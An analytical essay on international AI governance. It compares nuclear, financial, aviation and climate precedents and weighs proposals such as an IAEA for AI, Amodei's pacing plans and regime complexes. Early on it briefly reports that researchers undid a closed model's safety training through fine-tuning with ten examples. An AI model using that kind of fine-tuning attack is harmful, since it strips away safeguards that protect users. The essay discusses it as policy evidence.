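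He also argues that restrictions can push people towards services that are harder to monitor, citing a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This is fairly weak support, because office workers who ignore company policy are very different from countries that lose access to open models. His point about safety features is stronger. Researchers compromised the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service, using as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore doesn't by itself protect its safeguards, though a company can close such a loophole, which nobody can do once people have downloaded a model.

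Yet Gomes proposes an international body modelled partly on the IAEA. It would check how people use advanced chips and leave the models open. He compares published weights to encryption, and chips to equipment that governments can trace, so he uses a different precedent for each.

### Who relies on which dimensions

The table summarises these positions. A dash means the dimension plays little part in the case.

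| Dimension | Supporters of an agency | Critics | Advocates of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Possibly existential | Uncertain, and AI isn't itself a weapon | Real, but public scrutiny reduces it |
| Dual use | A reason for safeguards | Civilian uses matter more | For Gomes, a reason for international oversight |
| Physical chokepoint | Chips and data centres | Leaky and temporary | For Gomes, the best place for controls |
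| General purpose | Less of a problem if rules cover only frontier AI | A central objection | – |
| Diffusion | Few can afford frontier training | Good models are easy to copy | Mostly a benefit |
| Private control | Only a few companies to watch | Companies move faster than states | Too few companies have too much power |
| Access | A second task for the agency | – | The central concern |

All three groups would give AI the same score in the row on private control, since companies lead its development. But Belfield thinks a small number of companies makes inspection easier, the critics think private control makes regulation harder, and advocates of openness see the companies' power as part of the danger. A matrix that measures only AI's distance from each precedent would miss this disagreement about what private control implies.

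### Belfield's three replies

Belfield answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that states agreed about nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but don't agree about AI. He replies that the main governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing models will produce better evidence of the risks.

There was less agreement in the nuclear case than the objection implies, since the Baruch Plan had failed a decade earlier and the superpowers were still building up their arsenals. But Belfield may expect too much from testing. In September 2026, after two years in which far more evidence had become available, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

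The second objection is that AI is software, so inspectors have nothing physical to check. Belfield accepts this for finished models but not for training, which he compares to enriching uranium in centrifuges. He is right about large training runs, as the evidence on chips showed, but his reply doesn't address models that anyone can download.

Some critics also say the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. An AI agency might copy only some of these tasks, so an overall verdict on the IAEA isn't much use. Gomes adds that the IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council but relies on states to impose export controls. An AI agency would probably depend on the same governments, however good its inspectors were.

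The two sides are closer than the label "IAEA for AI" makes them seem. Belfield discusses a rival proposal for an organisation that would certify whole countries' regulation, as ICAO does, instead of inspecting companies and data centres. He calls the difference a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn also recommend ICAO as a model, so it might be more productive to debate who should inspect what than whether AI is like nuclear technology.

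### What 43 studies do with the nuclear analogy

Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language publications. She kept works mainly about AI governance or risk that drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations.

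These rules suit a review of the lessons people draw, but they favour researchers who found the nuclear case worth studying. The sample therefore can't show what share of AI researchers find the analogy useful, though it includes plenty of criticism, especially of an IAEA for AI.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear material used | One lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The 1930s and 1940s | Physicists' attempts at secrecy had limited or ambiguous success |
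| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Threats against AI infrastructure might deter a bid for dominance |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Making permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart would help inspectors |
| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Liability law could make operators carry insurance against accidents |

A mismatch on one dimension may matter in only some of these areas. For example, AI's lack of anything like enriched uranium is a serious problem for a non-proliferation treaty but not for a law that requires companies to carry insurance.

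The similarities researchers usually cite between AI and nuclear technology are transformative power, dual use, strategic importance and the scale of possible harm. These are mostly reasons to govern AI, while the differences, such as intangible software and private control, are mostly reasons why governing it will be hard. Someone can accept both lists and conclude that AI is as serious as nuclear technology but needs different methods of governance. A single distance score would average the two lists and couldn't express this conclusion.

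Hatz defends the analogy despite its poor fit, and this defence is more convincing when the analogy is used for concepts and warnings than when it is used for ambitious proposals. A bold precedent such as the Baruch Plan can widen debate, but it can also make a proposal sound more practical than it is.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* more explicitly chooses a precedent for each question. It compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for how it spreads. The nuclear comparison leads to audits and export controls, the industrial one to retraining and competition policy, and the computing one to concern about privacy and market concentration.

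This avoids a false choice between precedents but doesn't settle conflicts between their lessons. For example, export controls on sensitive capabilities can clash with open standards meant to disperse power. The paper offers five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies, including whether computing power still limits progress and whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm. These tests could show when the nuclear precedent deserves more weight, but someone would first have to set thresholds for them.

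### Precedents in the 2026 debate on pacing AI

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) first proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He claims only that this arrangement has worked elsewhere as a way to check on a company, not that AI resembles banking in general.

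The comparison is reasonable, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators would come at the company's invitation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly addresses this difference by including embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

Amodei's model for a limit on how fast AI may improve itself is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), according to The New Indian Express. The newspaper objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but nobody can see from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself. It points out that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they couldn't. Embedded evaluators might partly solve this, but only in countries that let them in.

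Anthropic has also used arms control as a warning about timing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that the verification regimes for agreements such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took decades to build, and that "We don't have that long." Anthropic and its head have therefore used banking as a precedent for access, SALT for a limit and the missile treaty for timing. Choosing a precedent for each function is more careful than looking for the single closest one. The risk is that people check each precedent only on the feature that made it attractive.

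None of these comparisons covers whether a rival would see the proposal as fair. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping advanced chips from it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Boudreaux and colleagues say the Baruch Plan failed because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, which suggests that a matrix for treaties needs a column for perceived fairness.

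### Interest, hazard or forecast?

Self-interest is the easiest explanation for why people choose different dimensions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down, though he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Mozilla claimed in 2024 that companies with closed models cite misuse as part of "a clear agenda to stifle competition".

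Such accusations are hard to test because self-interest could make a leading company want regulation that keeps rivals out, or oppose regulation because it has the most to lose. People from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models, signed the openness statement, but so did people from universities and campaign groups. Even if an accusation of self-interest is correct, the argument may still be right.

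Better evidence would come from cases where a company's arguments conflict with its interests. A company is more credible when it supports a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals. It would be suspicious if a company stopped citing nuclear risks soon after falling behind, with no new evidence about those risks. Amodei's promise to admit evaluators before any law required it is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the promise may also please customers and regulators.

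The two sides may instead have different hazards in mind. OpenAI's 2023 proposal, for example, used one precedent for superintelligence and another for existing systems. Horowitz and Kahn mostly discuss AI as it is now, but they concede that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. Researchers could test this explanation by asking both sides to rate the precedents for the same narrow hazard, such as a company losing control of a frontier model. If the ratings converge, the original disagreement was largely about hazards.

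Differing forecasts are the third possibility. Belfield assumes that leading models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt it. Suppose that an agency is worth B if chips remain a bottleneck and costs 5 in wasted effort if they don't. If p is the probability that they do, then

expected value = pB − 5(1 − p)

A supporter might put B at 10 and p at 70%, while a critic puts B at 4 and p at 30%. The table shows all four combinations of these invented numbers.

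| | p = 70% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 10 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| B = 4 | 1.3 | −2.3 |

Both people would change their minds about the agency if they swapped forecasts, but not if they swapped views of its benefits. They could spend years arguing about how terrible AI might be when they disagree about chips. With other numbers, their views of the benefits could decide the answer, so researchers would need to ask real supporters and critics to estimate both the forecast and the benefits.

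I suspect much of Belfield's dispute with Horowitz and Kahn is about hazards and forecasts, because each side says what would weaken its case and their answers overlap. The dispute with advocates of openness seems to depend more on values. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may oppose a closed regime even if it would work.

### Do analogies guide decisions or justify them?

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied a similar question in *Analogies at War* (1992). Sceptics had argued that officials decide first and then look for a historical case to justify their choice. Khong used declassified documents and interviews to examine the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South.

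He found that officials relied on analogies in private discussions as well as in speeches. He also asked whether an analogy could explain which option they chose. The lesson they drew from Munich in 1938, that giving in to aggression invites more of it, was a reason to fight but gave little guidance on how. Korea was a more specific guide, because China had entered that war when American forces approached its border. This gave President Johnson a reason to intervene in Vietnam without invading the North, which is roughly what he did.

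Khong concluded that analogies did influence the decisions and that officials used them badly, choosing cases for superficial similarities and continuing to use them despite contrary evidence. George Ball, a senior State Department official, listed important differences between Korea and Vietnam but failed to persuade his colleagues. Khong's evidence is good, but it doesn't completely rule out the sceptics' view, because people can also rationalise in private.

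His test of detail also works for AI proposals. Belfield takes specific features from nuclear history, including the IAEA's two tasks, its limited beginnings and the treaty behind it. The agency OpenAI proposes could restrict how companies deploy their systems, a power the IAEA doesn't have over reactors. The precedent seems to have shaped Belfield's design more than OpenAI's proposal, which uses it mainly as a familiar example of international inspection.

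Experiments suggest that influence runs both ways, and that an analogy can affect a person's judgement without their noticing. For *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had students read about an imaginary international crisis. Some versions contained irrelevant reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars, and others of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War versions favoured stronger intervention, although they didn't consider the crisis more similar to that war than the other students did.

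Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson found the reverse effect in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007). In their experiments on discrimination cases, people's policy views influenced how similar they thought an earlier case was to a new one. Neither study involved AI experts, but together they are a good reason not to treat a biased choice of precedent as proof of dishonesty.

### Safeguards and their limits

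A fair test of predictions requires publishing the dimensions in advance, which also stops authors from dropping a column once they see that it counts against their preferred precedent. Advance publication does less to prevent bias in choosing the columns, because anyone who knows the subject can guess that "physical chokepoint" will favour nuclear technology and "private control" won't. Authors should therefore also explain how each dimension affects the decision.

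Blind scoring protects the next step from bias. One person could score every precedent on a single dimension without seeing the other dimensions or knowing what the matrix is for. The author could then replace the precedents' names with letters before choosing the weights, as physicists sometimes hide a result from themselves until they have settled their method. But people would still recognise nuclear technology from its scores, and blinding can't correct a biased list of dimensions.

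The two sides could choose the columns together. Suppose supporters of an IAEA for AI nominate verifiability, chokepoint and harm, and critics nominate state control, pace and diffusion. In the invented matrix, nuclear technology is the closest precedent on the supporters' three dimensions, while finance and the internet tie for closest on the critics' three. On all six, the closest is finance, which neither side proposed.

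Such a procedure needs a rule against duplicate columns. If the supporters added two more columns measuring the chokepoint under other names, with the same gaps, nuclear technology would tie with finance at 10. The choice of participants also matters. Two American experts might include every technical objection and still omit the column on fairness that a Chinese official would put first.

Joint work doesn't guarantee agreement either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After long discussions, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%.

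The easiest safeguard is to ask which dimension would reverse the conclusion. An experiment reported in *Considering the Opposite* (1984) lends some support to this kind of question. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies that reached opposite conclusions. People told to be fair and unbiased still favoured the study they agreed with. This bias largely disappeared when people were asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if its result had been the opposite. Someone building a matrix could similarly ask whether they would keep each column if it favoured the other precedent.

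People can dodge the question by naming a change they are sure will never happen, or by raising a new objection if the change they named does happen. Their answers should therefore include a number and a date. For example, Belfield, and Horowitz and Kahn, could each state how many chips a leading training run would have to need in 2030, and what share of the chip supply a few countries would have to control, for an IAEA-style agency to be worth building.

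## Combining several partial fits into one design

Authors who compare AI with many precedents usually conclude that none of them fits it as a whole. Many then list the functions that AI governance has to perform, such as assessing the science or checking on training runs, and borrow from a different institution for each. Amodei did this on a small scale, using bank supervision as a precedent for access to companies and SALT as one for limits.

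### Functions first, precedents second

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list eight functions and ask which would serve each of four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk. Of their 32 answers, nine are "yes", eight are "maybe" and 15 are "no". Five of the eight maybes concern safe development. The paper then groups the functions into four possible institutions, each with precedents.

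| Proposed institution | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | The IPCC and the scientific panel on ozone | There is little research to assess, and governments may politicise the work |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | AI changes faster than standards, and states may not join |
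| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | It could spread dangerous models |
| AI Safety Project | Do joint safety research | The particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER | Companies may refuse access to their models, and may lose safety researchers to the project |

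The yes, no and maybe answers are about functions and goals, so they don't help anyone choose between precedents. That choice matters most in the second row. FATF publishes lists of countries with weak rules, ICAO audits governments, and the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. An official who wants "standards and monitoring" still has to decide which of these powers to copy. Ho and colleagues don't claim their grouping is the best one, and they suggest the commission and the safety project could easily be combined.

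Maas and José Jaime Villalobos's 2023 review, *International AI Institutions*, instead sorts existing proposals into seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. Emergency response isn't among the eight functions in the earlier list, so an author who started from that list might never think of a crisis hotline. The choice of functions can therefore affect the answer, much as the choice of columns does in an ordinary matrix.

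### Five security agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements on their purpose, powers, structure and record of non-compliance. The five include the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

| Arrangement | Checks | Who decides | A failure |
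|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors visit nuclear sites | A board of 35 states, which can refer cases to the UN Security Council | Iran hid part of its nuclear programme |
| START treaties on nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia inspect each other's sites | The two governments, by consensus | Russia stopped allowing inspections |
| OPCW | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that a state can't refuse | A council of 41 states | Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined |
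| Wassenaar Arrangement | None | All members, by consensus | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | States report on themselves | Members, at periodic conferences | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with over 50,000 staff |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The table alone can't show this, because they looked for a case of non-compliance in every arrangement and found one in each. An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, exposed the Iranian violation in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet one.

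After the accusations against Iran, the IAEA sent inspectors, found that the country had broken its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send. These two cases suggest that inspectors are valuable partly because they can turn an accusation into an official finding. This would be useful for AI too, since the first evidence of a violation might come from an employee or a leak.

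The comparison also gives two reasons why the United States rejected an inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001. American officials worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets, and they thought a cheat could still hide a weapons programme. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone, where inspections are both too intrusive and too weak.

Good inspectors don't guarantee enforcement. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria from anything stronger. An AI agency that copied the OPCW's inspections and left punishment to the Security Council would have the same weakness, and the United States and China both have vetoes there.

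### Aviation, climate, organic food and open-source software

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, compares four regimes on five choices that the designers of AI governance face. His ratings, in shortened form, are:

| Choice | Aviation | Climate | Organic food | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | High, with local implementation | Low | Fairly low | Very low |
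| Monitoring and enforcement | Robust and costly | More monitoring than enforcement | Minimal and inconsistent | Open code, but no formal enforcement |
| Rules | Mostly enduring | Adaptive | Still adapting | Adaptive |
| Leadership | Governments, with industry | Shared | Mostly private | Spread among technical experts |
| Social scope | Narrow, mainly safety | Mixed | Moderate | Broad |

Schiff finds AI governance closest to climate governance on centralisation, because states agree on broad goals and decide the details themselves. On monitoring, he sees a mixture of all four regimes. Some AI rules require strict testing, as in aviation, while private auditors and voluntary labels resemble the organic food business.

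Some organic food producers hire their own auditors and can choose a lenient one or a label with easy standards. An AI company could do the same unless someone else appoints its auditor.

### What changes when the rows are institutions

Allen and Chan rated AI's characteristics as a technology, and their ratings could be wrong. When Schiff calls AI governance decentralised, he is describing what governments have chosen so far, which they could change. The resemblance between AI governance and the climate regime is therefore no reason to copy that regime. Schiff also says that most countries have failed to meet their climate targets.

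Rating institutions keeps an author from mistaking the results of governance for features of a technology, which could happen in the earlier tables. But it hides the conditions an institution depends on. "Robust enforcement" in the aviation column leaves out the fact that airlines need permission to land abroad, which gives every government an easy way to punish an unsafe airline. AI companies, by contrast, can often serve foreign customers without permission.

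Borrowing by function also creates designs that nobody has tried. Choosing one entry from each of the five rows in Schiff's table gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible designs, only four of which describe his actual regimes. Schiff warns that the five choices are entangled, so some combinations would probably fail. For example, it is hard to see who would pay for aviation's inspections in a regime as loosely organised as open-source software. Even if each part has a good record, that is only weak evidence that a new combination would work.

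### Regime complexes

A designer who borrows from several institutions may well end up creating several instead of one. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, "a loosely-coupled set of specific regimes". It lies between one comprehensive regime and complete fragmentation. The climate complex includes the UN convention, the IPCC, World Bank programmes and clubs such as the G20.

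Nobody designed this set as a whole. In their 2010 discussion paper, an earlier version of the article, Keohane and Victor give three reasons why it arose. Climate change involves many different problems, so no single institution suits them all. A comprehensive deal would require concessions that many states don't think worthwhile. And governments that have already invested in one institution resist replacing it.

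The discussion paper proposes six criteria for judging a regime complex:

- Its parts support one another.
- Someone can hold members to its standards.
- Its rules are appropriate and members mostly follow them.
- The rules are clear enough for people to plan long-term investments.
- It can survive shocks.
- Its rules match the science and can change when necessary.

Keohane and Victor rated the climate complex low on all six criteria. They still thought that a complex that met the criteria would be better than any comprehensive regime states might realistically accept. That claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the alternative regime. In the published article, they saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to meet widely discussed goals. Climate is therefore good evidence that regime complexes last, but not that they solve the problem.

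Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick apply the idea to AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expect separate institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and promote collective security. This would let membership vary by task and let work begin without a treaty.

Klein and Patrick also consider where each favourite precedent stops fitting AI. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of assessments, by which time a report on AI would be badly out of date, so Klein and Patrick suggest several smaller panels, like the three that advise on the ozone layer. ICAO covers one industry and only governments can join, whereas AI affects almost every industry and companies lead its development. The International Labour Organization might be a better precedent for membership, because employers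 and workers send representatives alongside governments.

### One organisation or many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives efficiency and political power as the main arguments for a central organisation. One body can avoid duplicated work and speak with more authority. A small country may also find it easier to take part, because it can send experts to one set of meetings but not to ten.

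However, a central body may be slow and brittle. It also has to balance strict rules against wide membership, because states that dislike the rules may stay out. With several institutions, a few willing states can adopt strict rules in one while nearly all states join another.

Cihon and colleagues think the result depends on the details. They think a well-designed central body could work for a coherent set of issues. If governance stays fragmented, they want someone to monitor whether it is "self-organising or simply inadequate". That is sensible, but the two can look alike for years, because new institutions with few links between them might be starting to organise themselves or might never do so. Deadlines for particular results, such as a shared standard for reporting accidents, would make the difference easier to see.

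### Any precedent fits somewhere

The claim that a precedent partly fits AI is hard to disprove. In the invented matrix of six precedents, AI scores 3, 5, 1, 5, 3 and 5 on the six dimensions. If a gap of one point or less counts as a fit, even climate, the most distant precedent, fits on two dimensions. Biotechnology fits on five but is three points away on chokepoints.

A made-up precedent would do about as well. If each of its six scores is drawn at random from 1 to 5, the probability that it fits AI on at least one dimension but not on all six is

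1 − (0.4² × 0.6⁴) − (0.6² × 0.4⁴) ≈ 97%.

The conclusion that several precedents partly fit AI is therefore almost guaranteed before anyone studies a case. It also doesn't explain why an author chose aviation for standards instead of, for example, shipping.

A defender can reply that the general conclusion is only a starting point, and that the specific borrowings can be tested. That reply holds if the author explains why the borrowed part worked. For example, the G7 countries created FATF in 1989 without a treaty, but banks tend to avoid countries on its blacklist. An author who wants a similar body for AI is claiming that a low rating would deprive a country of something it needs and can't easily get elsewhere. That claim could be false, for instance if low-rated countries could rely on free models.

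### Parts that depend on one another

A part borrowed from an earlier system can depend heavily on the rest of that system. The IAEA, for example, existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in those years it mostly inspected individual plants and materials. The treaty then required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, the agency still inspects only particular facilities.

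This is fairly strong evidence that the treaty matters, because the same agency has much wider access in countries that joined. It isn't conclusive, since governments that wanted nuclear weapons had a reason both to stay out and to keep inspectors away.

Circumstances helped the treaty work. Klein and Patrick say states that wanted civilian nuclear technology had to accept strict conditions, because both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of weapons and no one else supplied the technology. If the United States attached similar conditions to AI, China might offer AI without them.

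Belfield avoids the mistake of copying only the agency by including a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models, and leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase. Such a project could make China less willing to join the chip agreement, even if each part makes sense separately.

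Conditions can also disappear after an institution is built. Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* argues that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics. A design that uses access to chips as its main reward is especially vulnerable, because any given capability takes fewer chips to achieve each year.

### Gaps, overlap and forum shopping

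Several institutions may be more resilient than one, depending on whether they do the same job. Suppose each institution has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that every function is performed |
|---|---|
| One organisation performs all four functions | 80% |
| Four organisations each perform one function | 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% |
| Eight organisations work in pairs, with each pair covering one function | (1 − 0.2²)⁴ ≈ 85% |

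Splitting up the work helps only if each function has a backup, and even then eight organisations do only slightly better than one. The table understates the case for specialised bodies in one respect, because a single organisation with four tasks is probably harder to create. If it fails, all four functions also fail together. But assuming that the specialised bodies fail independently favours them, because a breakdown in relations between Washington and Beijing could disable several at once.

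Overlap also permits forum shopping, in which a state or company chooses whichever institution suits it best. Klein and Patrick worry that dissatisfied states will set up rival bodies and weaken the original ones. But the same freedom can help cooperation continue. When Russia blocked updates to the Wassenaar lists, other members imposed export controls outside the arrangement, which they could do because it had no monopoly on such controls. Whether forum shopping is harmful depends largely on whether the new forum has stronger or weaker rules than the old one.

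Some evidence indicates that order can develop without a central authority. *Order out of Chaos* uses network analysis to study the many public and private rules for managing carbon, and finds that the private rules are anchored in the public ones. Abbott (2013), in *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, suggests that leading organisations can help by linking institutions, supporting weak ones and encouraging new ones to fill gaps.

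Both replies are encouraging about coherence, but neither shows that emissions fell as a result. Both also assume that there are public rules to build on. Private carbon rules could refer to existing public ones, but binding public rules for frontier AI are still rare. The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious candidate for private AI rules to build on, if companies elsewhere choose to follow it.

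### A design with its conditions marked

The illustrative design below borrows one part for each of five functions. The third column gives a condition the part depends on, and the last column gives the situation in early October 2026.

| Function | Borrowed part | Supporting condition | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The IPCC's expert assessments | Enough published research, and access to leading models | A UN scientific panel exists but can't compel companies to share data |
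| Rate countries' rules | FATF's reviews and lists | A low rating must cost a country something it needs | The UN dialogue is a place for discussion and doesn't rate anyone |
| Inspect large training runs | The IAEA's inspections | A treaty must oblige states to admit inspectors | No treaty, though six American companies have agreed to outside auditors |
| Share access | Gavi's pooled funding | Recipients need electricity, internet connections and trained staff | Many free models, but no fund on Gavi's scale |
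| Warn of emergencies | The Moscow–Washington hotline | Each government must know about accidents in its own country and trust the other's warnings | The United States and China have agreed on an incident channel |

The scientific panel is the closest to its precedent. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and, like the IPCC, are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Its annual report avoids the IPCC's long delays. However, the IPCC can rely on published research, and the panel can do so only in part. The IPCC's 2021 scientific assessment drew on about 14,000 papers, while much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. The panel's mandate also leaves out military AI.

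Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) traces the incident channel to the September summit between Trump and Xi. A hotline is one of the easier precedents to borrow, because it needs no inspectors and reveals only what each side chooses to say. But the original hotline connected two governments that controlled their own nuclear weapons. The U.S. and Chinese governments would first have to learn of an AI accident from a company, so the channel needs each country to require companies to report incidents quickly.

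The White House accord matches its row in the table least closely. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord may produce useful audits, but it gives foreign governments no reason to believe them. The company hires and pays the auditor, which makes the arrangement more like organic food certification than IAEA inspection.

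These bodies also leave gaps. If a French company released a dangerous open model, the EU's rules would apply, but the accord and the US–China channel wouldn't cover the company. The UN panel could describe the danger in its next report and the dialogue could discuss it, but neither could order the company to do anything.

Klein and Patrick predicted roughly this order in 2024. They expected a scientific body first, slower progress on standards, hard bargaining over access and the most trouble over security, where they thought crisis preparation might be easier than a treaty. Their forecast has been fairly accurate so far, though it was also fairly safe, since governments give up very little by commissioning a report or opening a hotline. Inspections and country ratings would be a much harder test, because both require governments to accept an outsider's judgement of what happens inside their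 borders.
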